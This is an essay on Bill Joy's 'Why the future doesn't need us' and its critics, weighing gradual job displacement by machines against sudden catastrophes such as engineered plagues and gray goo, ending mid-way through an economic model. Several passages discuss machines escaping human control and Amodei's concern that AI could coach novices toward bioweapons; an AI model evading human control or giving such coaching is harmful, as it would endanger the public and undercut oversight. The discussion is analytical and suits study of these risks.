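# Gradual technological displacement and sudden catastrophe as competing priorities

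## Bill Joy's essay and the two dangers it joined

New technology can harm people slowly or suddenly. Slow harm comes when machines take over human work over years or decades, and people lose their incomes or their say in how society runs. Sudden harm could come from an engineered plague, or from a machine that escaped human control and did its damage within weeks. Attention, money and political effort are limited, so people who worry about both kinds of harm have to decide which to address first.

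Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine Wired, joined the fears of gradual displacement and sudden catastrophe in a single argument. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and on the Java programming language, and he insisted that he was no Luddite. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy was most troubled by a passage that he then learned was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician who had killed three people with bombs over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought his reasoning needed an answer.

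### The slow danger

Kaczynski starts by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, so that no work needs human effort. In that case, either the machines make their own decisions or some humans keep control of them.

In the first case, people choose, step by step, to let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Nobody hands over power, and no machine seizes it. Meanwhile, the systems that keep society running grow so complex that no human could make the necessary decisions competently. By then, people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

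In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A milder one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind one might keep people fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but they would have about as much freedom as domestic animals.

Both cases depend on complete automation. Joy ends his quotation just before Kaczynski describes a much more ordinary danger that does not require it. In the manifesto as The Washington Post (1995) printed it, Kaczynski then supposes that artificial intelligence fails and human work remains necessary. He argues that machines would still take over the simpler tasks and leave a growing surplus of workers at the lower levels of ability, while employers demanded ever more training and reliability from the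 rest. He claimed that this was already happening.

Joy found an economic route to human extinction in the work of Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics research programme. In the extract that Joy reproduces, Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America. After the isthmus of Panama rose and connected the Americas, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, with only slight advantages in metabolism and nervous system. Moravec argued that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to humans without attacking anyone. They would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could pay. This claim rests on contestable economics about what human work would still earn. Because real markets aren't completely free, Moravec thought governments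 could tax the output of robot labour and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

Moravec didn't share Joy's horror at where this led. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines the "children of our minds" and said we would want them to outdistance us. Joy thought growing computer power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, whereas Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

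Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines and was building a clock to run for 10,000 years. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was speaking only about Kurzweil's scenario, in which humans merge with robots, and he had already said that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Joy records no direct rebuttal over dinner, but he writes that Hillis seemed at peace with the risks and that he was not. Later in the essay, he objects that whatever survived such a merger would probably not be human in any sense we understand.

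Hillis's answer would be a weak reply to Kaczynski. In Kaczynski's story, people lose control by getting used to each change, so the slow pace is part of the danger. But a slow process also gives people time to notice it and respond, and they would need that time to enact Moravec's taxes. How reassuring gradual change is therefore depends on what people do while it is happening.

### The sudden danger

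Joy's second fear came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. In it, a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a contagious disease. Joy remarks that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

Two properties of the new technologies worried Joy, and the first was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an organism or tiny machine that copies itself can become many, and thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion. Joy knew the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables machines or brings down a service. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices from individual molecules) and robotics would bring runaway copying into the physical world.

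The second property is ease of access. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually been large. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction. Companies were also developing them for sale, so the knowledge would spread through ordinary commerce. The two properties are worse together than either is alone, because wide access increases the number of people who could start a disaster and replication means that none of them would need an arsenal.

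Joy's most extreme example came from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem", and Joy stressed that a simple laboratory accident could cause it. He thought the breakthrough needed to build such devices was likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time.

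His fears about biology have held up better. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, quotes Joy's lines on small groups and builds on them in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both, because a person who can make a plague usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. An AI system that coached a novice step by step over weeks or months would remove that protection. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that such systems were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. These are a developer's figures about its own products. Amodei also grants that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for such a project, or dislike a weapon that could infect them, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

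Amodei also describes a biological counterpart to gray goo. The molecules of all living things have a particular handedness, and scientists might one day build "mirror" organisms with the opposite one. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, which could let them multiply unchecked and, at worst, destroy all life on Earth. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades.

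### The odds

Joy cited two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving, while admitting that people always accused him of optimism. Joy found neither estimate encouraging, and pointed out that both leave out terrible outcomes short of extinction.

Joy doesn't mention the period that Leslie's figure covers. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps 70 percent, which he considered "encouragingly high". If the risk were constant, a 30 percent chance of extinction over 500 years would be about 7 percent per century. That is still enormous, but much lower than a 30 percent chance within the lifetime of Joy's readers.

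Leslie's number also reflects the dangers of particular technologies less than it appears to. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explained that he was at first inclined to put the five-century risk at about 5 percent, but raised it to 40 percent after considering the dangers in light of the "doomsday argument". According to this argument, we should hesitate to believe that we are among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, as we would be if humanity lasted for ages and spread through the galaxy. The argument is a reason to raise an existing estimate and doesn't produce one of its own, and people who reject it have no reason to raise their estimates as Leslie did.

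Joy's 30 percent also covers a slow danger. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, lists "computers replacing humans entirely" among the dangers, alongside new diseases and nanotechnology disasters. A reader who took the figure as the probability of an engineered plague or a gray goo accident would be counting part of the slow danger as well.

### One remedy for both

Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines for the whole biosphere, could malfunction and attack what they were meant to protect. The only option he saw left was *relinquishment*, which meant ceasing to develop the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

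Joy's main precedent for relinquishing the new technologies was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions. A 1972 treaty then embodied that decision. Joy wanted a similar verification system, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their research to inspectors in exchange for new protections for their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues, even at great personal sacrifice. He conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom. Kurzweil (2000) soon opposed the proposal in *Promise and Peril*, answering that the developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight. Even Amodei, who says Joy's essay had a profound impact on him,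 rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

Joy never says which danger should come first. He comes nearest when he writes that "most of all" the power of destructive self-replication should give us pause. Elsewhere he calls an arms race in the new technologies perhaps the greatest risk. He doesn't compare a slow danger with a sudden one in either remark, and self-replication is part of both dangers he describes, since a plague copies itself and so would the robots he expected to become a new species and displace us.

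Joy could leave the question open because he had the same remedy, relinquishment, for both dangers. But relinquishment suits an engineered plague better than it suits displacement. With a plague there is at least something definite to withhold, such as a method for making the organism. Displacement depends on no such secret. Joy writes of small advances, each of them sensible, that add up to great power and great danger, and it's hard to say which of them a government should have forbidden. Moravec's taxes, a remedy for displacement, might keep people alive in an economy of robots but would do nothing to stop gray goo. Amodei also proposes separate measures. Against biological attack he wants safeguards on AI systems and screening of orders for synthetic genes. For workers he suggests better data on job losses and help from employers in finding people new roles. If the remedies differ, work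 on one danger mostly takes effort away from the other.

### What it means to put one danger first

*Gradual displacement* is the replacement of human labour by machines, task by task, over years or decades. A *sudden catastrophe* is a rare event that does enormous harm within days to a few years. The boundary between them can be unclear. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which would be very fast for gradual displacement.

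An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. It may happen gradually or suddenly, so the speed of a disaster does not determine whether humanity can recover from it.

| | Recoverable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Machines take over most farm work, and workers move to other jobs | Robot industries bid land and energy beyond human reach, and people die out |
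| **Sudden** | An engineered plague kills millions, and the survivors rebuild | Gray goo destroys the biosphere within days |

Of these examples, only the shift away from farming has happened. As Amodei recounts it, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and a low single-digit percentage do now, while workers moved to factories and later to offices. "Recoverable" here describes humanity as a whole. It doesn't apply to people killed by a plague, or to some of those who lose their trade.

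A *priority* is a claim about where the next unit of effort, whether an hour of research or a million dollars, does the most good. The worst cell in the table shows the greatest harm, but the next million dollars could easily do more good elsewhere.

Suppose one danger has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, an average toll of one million, and another is certain to kill 50,000. The first is 20 times worse on average. Suppose also that another million dollars could either cut the first danger's probability by one ten-thousandth of its present value, saving 100 lives on average, or prevent 200 deaths from the second. The money should go to the smaller danger. Once the cheap measures against that danger run out, and another million dollars would save only 50 people there, the larger danger should come first, even though neither harm has changed in kind.

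Even if Joy's odds had been exact, they could not have settled the matter, because he did not estimate how much relinquishment, or any other use of the same effort, would lower them.

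## How Joy's critics framed the choice

Critics began answering Joy in mid-March 2000, as soon as the April issue reached readers. Most argued about what he should have weighed against the dangers he described, such as the cures that new technology might bring or the ability of governments and other institutions to respond. Few claimed that the dangers were impossible. People who accept different replies to Joy often have reason to rank gradual displacement and sudden catastrophe differently.

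### Odds as well as stakes

The programmer Hal Finney replied in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. He recalled the slogan "It's not the odds, it's the stakes" from discussions of the year-2000 computer bug. The bug did so little harm that he came to think the odds of a catastrophe had been close to zero, though he admitted he hadn't seen this in advance. He thought Joy was making much the same mistake. Human survival is an enormous stake, but if only the stakes mattered, any imaginable route to extinction would justify any sacrifice.

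Joy did give odds, though, citing Leslie's and Kurzweil's figures for extinction in general. He gave no separate estimates for an engineered plague, gray goo or a robot species. Finney's better complaint was that Joy had examined the risks of developing these technologies but not the risks of relinquishing them. Relinquishment would need nearly universal monitoring, and Joy didn't ask how dangerous such a system might become. He also didn't count the poor people who would suffer and die if halting technology also halted economic growth. Even a reader who accepted Leslie's 30 percent would still need an estimate of the harm that Joy's remedy might do.

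Anyone who follows Finney in insisting on odds has to multiply them by the number of deaths, and the result may still be alarming. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, said he was later able to dismiss it entirely. But with about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance means roughly 7,000 deaths on average, without counting anyone born later.

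Odds are also hard to infer from disasters that didn't happen. Finney pointed out that nuclear weapons had not ended the world, though many people had predicted they would. But even if the chance of a world-ending war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, humanity would have had a better than even chance of reaching 2000 without one. Fifty-five years of survival can rule out very high odds, but can't distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from almost no risk.

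Finney tried to show that two of Joy's dangers were less likely than Joy thought. Against Moravec's robots he cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by trading in what it is least bad at. On gray goo, he reported that list members had debated the matter at length and found it hard to design a replicator that comparable technology couldn't defeat. He dismissed genetic engineering as a collection of "scary frankenfood scenarios". This misread Joy, who had written that his main concern there was the narrower one that someone might create a plague. Finney therefore didn't estimate the likelihood of a plague, the sudden danger that has since proved most credible.

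### Change that people choose

Robin Hanson, then an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University, answered Finney within hours. In *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, Hanson (2000) called the essay a sermon and took its key intuition to be Joy's fear that robots would in no sense be our children. He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who concludes that the world is going to ruin because the young are unlike him, and who disinherits a grandson for becoming too different, forgetting how little his own distant ancestors would have approved of him. People have been happy and productive in a wide range of conditions, and Hanson thought a longer view of history would make Joy more accepting of descendants who "incrementally and voluntarily" chose to become more robotic.

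Hillis had told Joy over dinner that people would get used to the changes. Hanson added consent as a reason to accept them. Consent is a better reason than habit, because people also get used to things they would have refused if asked.

But when rivals face the same choice, competition can pressure each of them into an option that leaves them all worse off. Joy had written that the new technologies were advancing under "manifold financial incentives and competitive pressures". Suppose two people want the same job, which is worth 10 to each of them. A brain implant would guarantee the job against a rival without one, but getting it means giving up 3, in money or in some part of themselves that they would rather keep. If neither takes the implant, each has an even chance of the job, worth 5 on average. If only one takes it, that person ends up with 7 and the other with nothing. If both take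 it, their chances are even again, but each has given up 3 and is left with 2. Each person does better by taking the implant whatever the rival does, so both freely choose it and end up with 2 instead of the 5 they would have averaged if implants had never existed.

The example ignores any increase in output from the implants. If two workers with implants did the job well enough to make it worth more than 16, both would end up better off than they started. Hanson could fairly point to schooling, which people also pursue partly to keep up with one another, and which few of their descendants regret. A change driven by competition may not be harmful, but a long series of free choices can't prove that it is welcome.

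Hanson's reply also covers only part of the slow danger. People who can no longer afford to live because of Moravec's robot industries don't choose to become anything. Some Extropians were prepared to accept even that. Another message to the list, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), written before its author had read the essay, distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of all minds resembling ours. According to the message, Extropians would not support a world of gray goo, but some of them agreed with Moravec that robots were our "Mind Children" and that their succeeding us would be no more tragic than our biological children doing so. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because parents usually die of causes unrelated to their children's success, whereas Moravec's robots would take the resources that people were living on.

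Joy thought a society could make choices that individuals acting separately could not. In an interview with the online magazine Salon, which a subscriber quoted in *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (2000), he answered Moravec that people had designed their constitution and economic system, and so could choose what was in their interest, including a social safety net, whether or not it maximised "someone's notion of profit or destiny". The subscriber objected that Joy misunderstood spontaneous orders, which are systems, such as markets, that nobody plans. Joy and Hanson both wanted people to choose their future, but Hanson was content if each person consented to each step, while Joy wanted people to be able to decide together where the steps were leading.

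### The harm of delay

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, thought Joy had overlooked a slow harm that was already under way. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. He argued that people regard this as natural or even desirable because everyone has always died, one at a time. They are horrified when many people die at once but hardly notice the same number of separate deaths. More expected later generations to wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for anti-ageing research.

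"Serial extinction" is partly a play on words. When people die of old age, others are born and humanity continues, but nobody is born after an extinction. The two are alike only for someone who gives no weight to later generations. Deaths from ageing also count against relinquishment only if the abandoned research would have prevented them, and no treatment has stopped ageing in the 26 years since More wrote. He was right about the omission, however, because ordinary disease kills people even if nothing new goes wrong. Kurzweil could cite human insulin and better AIDS treatments as benefits biotechnology had already produced by 2000.

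More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, while disbelief gains little and may bring infinite punishment, so belief is the best bet even without evidence. According to More, Joy had "loaded the dice" by treating relinquishment as a small sacrifice that would protect against an enormous loss.

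The comparison with Pascal's argument isn't entirely fair. That argument works for any probability above zero because the reward is infinite. Joy was worried about a finite loss, as More allowed, and cited odds that were far from tiny. The dispute is easier to see with three quantities: *L*, the loss from extinction; *r*, the amount by which relinquishment would lower its probability; and *C*, the loss from giving up the technologies. Relinquishment is worthwhile if *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Joy in effect assumed that *r* was large and *C* was bearable.

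More thought relinquishment would do huge harm, because billions of people were suffering from problems that the technologies might solve. Joy could answer that objection by arguing that a catastrophe would do even more harm. But More also thought relinquishment would make a catastrophe more likely. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, and he expected a partial ban to disarm responsible people while leaving dangerous abilities with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". If he was right, the case against relinquishment grows stronger as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

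So a great deal depends on whether continued research helps defenders more than attackers. More assumed that it does and wanted open societies to speed up work on defences against nanotechnology and engineered diseases. Joy assumed the reverse, writing that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. Neither gave much evidence. The answer may also differ between technologies, in which case no single value of *r* applies to Joy's whole programme.

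Virginia Postrel, an editor-at-large at the libertarian magazine Reason, also thought a ban would fail. Joy had described what would follow "if we could agree, as a species" on what we want. Postrel replied in *Joy, to the World* (2000) that more than six billion people with their own purposes can't agree on anything, and that a ban without agreement would require inspectors in every garage and basement on the planet. Poor countries would want the new technologies for the abundance they might bring, governments would want them as weapons, and rich eccentrics would pay for research that might cure someone they loved.

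Postrel's alternative was "a portfolio of resilient responses". She noted that the United States had given up biological weapons but had kept its Centers for Disease Control and continued to vaccinate its troops. A society that can't foresee or prevent every hazard should have many ways to recover from one. This is sensible advice for a plague that kills millions, but it is less helpful against gray goo, which could leave no survivors to recover.

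Besides his numerical argument, More wrote that he might not choose relinquishment even if it improved our chances of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate and valued the search for knowledge and the drive to exceed human limits. Better estimates of *r* or *C* can't settle that part of his disagreement with Joy.

### Giving up less

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers more than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public discussions against people who thought the technologies weren't feasible. But he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. Nanotechnology, for example, grows out of a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. If governments banned the whole field, Kurzweil expected the work to go underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible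 people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

He proposed *fine-grained relinquishment*, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while continuing research in the field around them. One of his examples was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. It asked researchers not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was the "Broadcast Architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the people running the server could stop the copying by withholding them.

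Kurzweil conceded that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in current biology because living things carry their own instructions. He speculated that nanotechnology might one day take over the role of DNA. His cleverest safeguard therefore offered no protection against the plague that most worried Joy. It would also bind only those who agreed to it. More supported narrow limits of this kind but admitted that less cautious developers would refuse them.

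Kurzweil's argument also has some tension in it. To show that broad bans can't work, he quoted and agreed with Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep only the good, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. Yet fine-grained relinquishment depends on separating bad designs from good ones. The two positions are compatible if whole fields are entangled but some individual designs are not, though someone then has to show that each design can be separated.

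Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had improved along with the viruses, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by arguing that this strengthened his case. Because they are rarely deadly, he said, more people are willing to release them and defenders are fairly relaxed, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a far more intense response. He may have been right about the intensity, but defenders of computer networks learned from thousands of attacks that did little lasting harm, and they could often restore lost data from copies. People defending against a lethal replicator might have to succeed the first time.

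Freeman Dyson, a physicist whom Joy had quoted on the "technical arrogance" of weapons scientists, offered a better precedent for narrow restraint. He and Joy debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, where the organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position. In his account of the debate in The New York Review of Books (2003), Dyson described how biologists in the 1970s learned to join pieces of DNA and saw that someone might put genes for deadly toxins into common bacteria. Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a pause. Biologists around the world stopped such experiments for ten months, held two international conferences, and agreed on rules that forbade the most dangerous experiments and required containment for others. Dyson reported that no serious health hazard had arisen from the experiments in the following 25 years.

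Dyson also described what followed the American decision to give up biological weapons, which Joy had called a "shining example" of relinquishment. The decision led to the treaty against them, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then violated on a large scale until 1991. This was the kind of cheating that More and Postrel expected. Dyson still thought the world was better off with the treaty, because it gave governments legal grounds to act when they discovered a weapons programme. The American decision had never depended on Soviet honesty. The biologist Matthew Meselson had persuaded Henry Kissinger, and through him President Nixon, that the American programme was more dangerous to the United States than to any enemy.

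Dyson opposed government censorship of research. He drew on the poet John Milton's 1644 speech defending unlicensed printing. Parliament had good reason to fear books, since religious differences had helped to cause terrible wars, but Milton argued that the state should punish a book only after it had done harm. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in this argument. The rule is hard to accept for an experiment whose first failure could cause a pandemic. It also fits badly with the pause that Dyson admired, since the biologists stopped their experiments before anyone had been hurt. His objection makes more sense if it was to governments imposing restraint, because the biologists had restrained themselves.

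By then, Joy's proposals had become more specific. Dyson quotes five first steps that Joy had published in The Washington Post. They included an international body to examine the dangers of new technology in public, and stricter liability, which would force companies to insure against the consequences of their work. Outright relinquishment came last and applied only to knowledge so dangerous that it would be better if nobody ever had it. Joy's position was much closer to Kurzweil's than their famous disagreement suggests.

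Selmer Bringsjord, an artificial intelligence specialist, narrowed the problem further by treating Joy's pessimism about robots as a question for engineers. Bringsjord (2006) asked how people could know in advance that a robot would act only within ethical codes its human overseers had approved. An answer would help with machines that escape control but would do little for displaced workers, since a robot can obey every rule and still do their jobs more cheaply.

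### Society as the missing factor

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left people out of his predictions. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once somebody takes the first step, the rest are trivial. Joy moved in this way from genetic engineering to a plague, from computer simulations of tiny machines to runaway ones, and from a molecule that can copy itself to a robot species. Brown and Duguid considered each of these an extremely large step, and they expected governments, courts, markets and social movements to intervene along the way, as they had with nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

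Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, added evidence to the argument. The number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell from 1994 to 1999, the first five-year span since 1960 in which it had done so, although many forecasters had expected the internet to free people from large organisations and let them work for themselves. Brown and Duguid also cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated in the 18th century that by 2000 population would grow 256-fold if unchecked, while food production would grow only ninefold. World population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

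Past mistakes of this kind are a good reason to distrust forecasts that consider only technology, but they don't show that every large step takes a long time. Joy had already written that the last step to uncontrolled replication need not be large and could surprise people, as the cloning of a mammal had.

Brown and Duguid argued more specifically that nothing can replicate without a suitable environment. Artificial replicators would start out weak and dependent on carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly also destroys its own means of spreading. This argument is much more reassuring about early nanotechnology than about an engineered plague, because the human body already provides a suitable environment for a pathogen, and someone who releases one for revenge may not care whether it dies out afterwards.

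Brown and Duguid also called Malthus and others "self-unfulfilling" prophets, whose warnings had moved society to prevent what they predicted. Failed predictions are therefore hard to interpret. Brown and Duguid cited the year-2000 bug as a danger that planned, collective action had averted, while Finney took it as a sign that there had been almost no danger. They accepted the awkward implication that if society prevents the disaster because Joy warned of it, he was right to raise the alarm. But they thought exaggerated alarm could also do harm. Malthus's calculations had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the 19th century, and a society that overestimated Joy's dangers might come to regard civil liberties as an expendable luxury.

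Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, was more sceptical of foresight in general. In *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column for MIT Technology Review, he called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of our acts. In passages the Foresight Institute reproduced in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't answer that about an invention they have lived with for generations, he argued, they can't decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He wanted to wait and see whether anything more than imagination supported the claims of danger.

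However, if we can't foresee a technology's effects, we can't predict that it will be safe. Waiting is a good policy when evidence is likely to arrive before most of the harm. That may well happen when machines replace workers over decades, but the first clear evidence of a plague could be the outbreak.

### Forecasts that failed

Several of these arguments relied on predictions about technology that have held up poorly. Brown and Duguid wrote that robots had an "inability to learn in any significant way", and reported that this had apparently led Toyota to consider putting humans back on many of its production lines. They also thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense, learning abilities or social skills of a five-year-old. For language and learning, this is plainly out of date. Today's leading AI systems learn from enormous quantities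 of text and other data, and they converse fluently on technical subjects. Amodei worries that one of them could coach a novice in making a plague, which is far beyond a five-year-old's abilities. The comparison has held up better for physical and social skills, and most AI systems still do most of their learning before release rather than from daily life, as a child does.

The mistake mainly weakens Brown and Duguid's reassurance about displacement. They thought software agents would complement human workers, because such programs were good at sorting data and poor at judgement and conversation. That reassurance now needs different support, but their claim that institutions shape technology never depended on machines learning slowly.

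Dertouzos wrote that faster chips wouldn't necessarily make machines smarter. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, replied that machines were already "getting smarter", and he has proved right. Dertouzos was correct that speed alone doesn't guarantee smarter machines, but faster chips made it possible to train the learning systems that followed. More's earlier remark that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward has not aged well, nor has his view that genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI.

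Joy was most wrong about nanotechnology, where the breakthrough he expected did not come in time. In 2003, Dyson observed that nothing remotely like an assembler (a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself) had appeared, and that the most useful products of nanotechnology were computer chips, which can't copy themselves. Kurzweil had been more cautious in 2000, estimating that assemblers were at least one decade away and probably more than two.

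Kurzweil's general method is still open to doubt. In Partisan Review (2002), he described a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had told him that nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil called this a good estimate at the current pace of progress, but he believed the pace was doubling every ten years. At that rate, a century's worth of progress takes only 25 to 30 years, depending on how one counts the doublings, which would put the danger around 2030, though the biologist's date currently looks more likely to be right.

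Correcting these errors changes the balance between Joy's dangers. His most extreme example of sudden catastrophe is less pressing than he expected. Machines that can do a wide range of human work have become more plausible than most of his critics allowed, which strengthens the case for worrying about displacement. If Amodei is right about coaching, the same progress also makes Joy's plague more worrying.

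### Which danger comes first

Under Finney's approach, either danger could take priority, depending on the estimates. He doubted both gray goo and the complete replacement of human workers, so these most extreme outcomes rank lower by his own estimates. The remaining dangers are a fairly likely loss of some people's work and an engineered plague. Finney never considered the plague's odds, so a reader would have to estimate them to rank the two.

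Hanson's argument favours putting sudden catastrophe first, because people might consent to a great deal of gradual change but never to a plague. But the argument applies only to changes that people would still accept if their rivals weren't making them. A worker who loses a job to a machine usually hasn't agreed to the change. That kind of displacement is still a harm, and it may be easy to underrate because the employers, customers and developers involved have all made ordinary free choices.

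More put the deaths already occurring from age and disease ahead of both of Joy's dangers, and thought faster technological progress was the way to reduce those deaths. He also believed that the more quickly and continuously people absorbed computing into their bodies and organisations, the lower the risk that machines would run out of control. If More was right, a government that slowed the adoption of AI to protect workers could make a sudden catastrophe more likely. But Kaczynski had described growing dependence on machines as the way people would lose control, and if he was right, the integration that More recommended would bring about the slow disaster. The two priorities conflict directly here, and more money wouldn't remove the conflict.

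Kurzweil's approach is easier to apply to sudden dangers than to displacement, which involves no single design to forbid. Even someone who thinks displacement will do more harm therefore has reason to expect more from an additional hour of work on replicators. The lack of a design to forbid also limits his remedy. Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and the same pressure leads an employer to replace workers when competitors are doing so.

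If Brown and Duguid are right about institutions, slow dangers are usually less urgent than sudden ones, because they give courts, regulators and protest movements time to act. The exception is slow changes that weaken the institutions themselves. The social forces Brown and Duguid list include unions, consumer boycotts and elected governments, which depend partly on people having work to withhold, money to spend and taxes to pay. A society that gradually lost these things would become less able to correct the problem, even though it had plenty of time to notice it.

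## How machines displace labour, and how far it has gone

Finney argued from comparative advantage that people would still have something to offer in an economy full of Moravec's robots. He was right, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned.

### A robot for rent

Suppose a robot can make 10 units of good A or 2 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of either. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only 1. Suppose also that they need one unit of B and as much A as possible. If the robot spends half an hour making the B, it can make 5 units of A in the other half, and the person can add 1, for a total of 6. If the person makes the B instead, the robot can make 10 units of A. The person should therefore specialise in B, and trading each unit of B for between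 1 and 5 units of A leaves both sides better off.

The person can charge as much as 5 units of A because the robot's time is scarce and making B takes it away from making A. If people can copy robots, someone who wants more B can instead rent an extra robot and leave the others at work on A. At a rent of $40 an hour, the extra robot makes B for $20 a unit, so nobody will pay a person more than $20 for the hour it takes to make one. If cheaper manufacturing and competition between owners bring the rent down to $2, nobody will pay more than $1 for that hour.

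The person still gains from trade at the lower rent, because making A would earn them only 20 cents an hour, less than making B. But if a worker needs to earn $3 an hour to survive, even the best-paid work available won't be enough once the rent falls below $6. Comparative advantage determines which work a person should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

The example assumes that survival still costs $3 after robots become cheap. An hour's pay buys 5 units of A at either rent, so the worker is no poorer in terms of what robots make. If robots also made all the food, housing and heat, those would get cheaper along with the robots. Wages can fall below subsistence only if people need something that cheap robots don't make cheap, such as land or energy. Robots use land and energy too, and Moravec expected their industries to outbid people for both. So whether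 people could live on their wages after full automation depends heavily on natural resources.

### Why wages might rise before they fall

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson built a similar idea into a model of a whole economy. Machines had historically mostly raised the demand for human labour, but many computer researchers expected them to replace it eventually, and he wanted to reconcile the two. Horses had gone through both stages. Carriages made them more useful, and then cars replaced them.

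In the simplest version of the model, one equation gives the economy's output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

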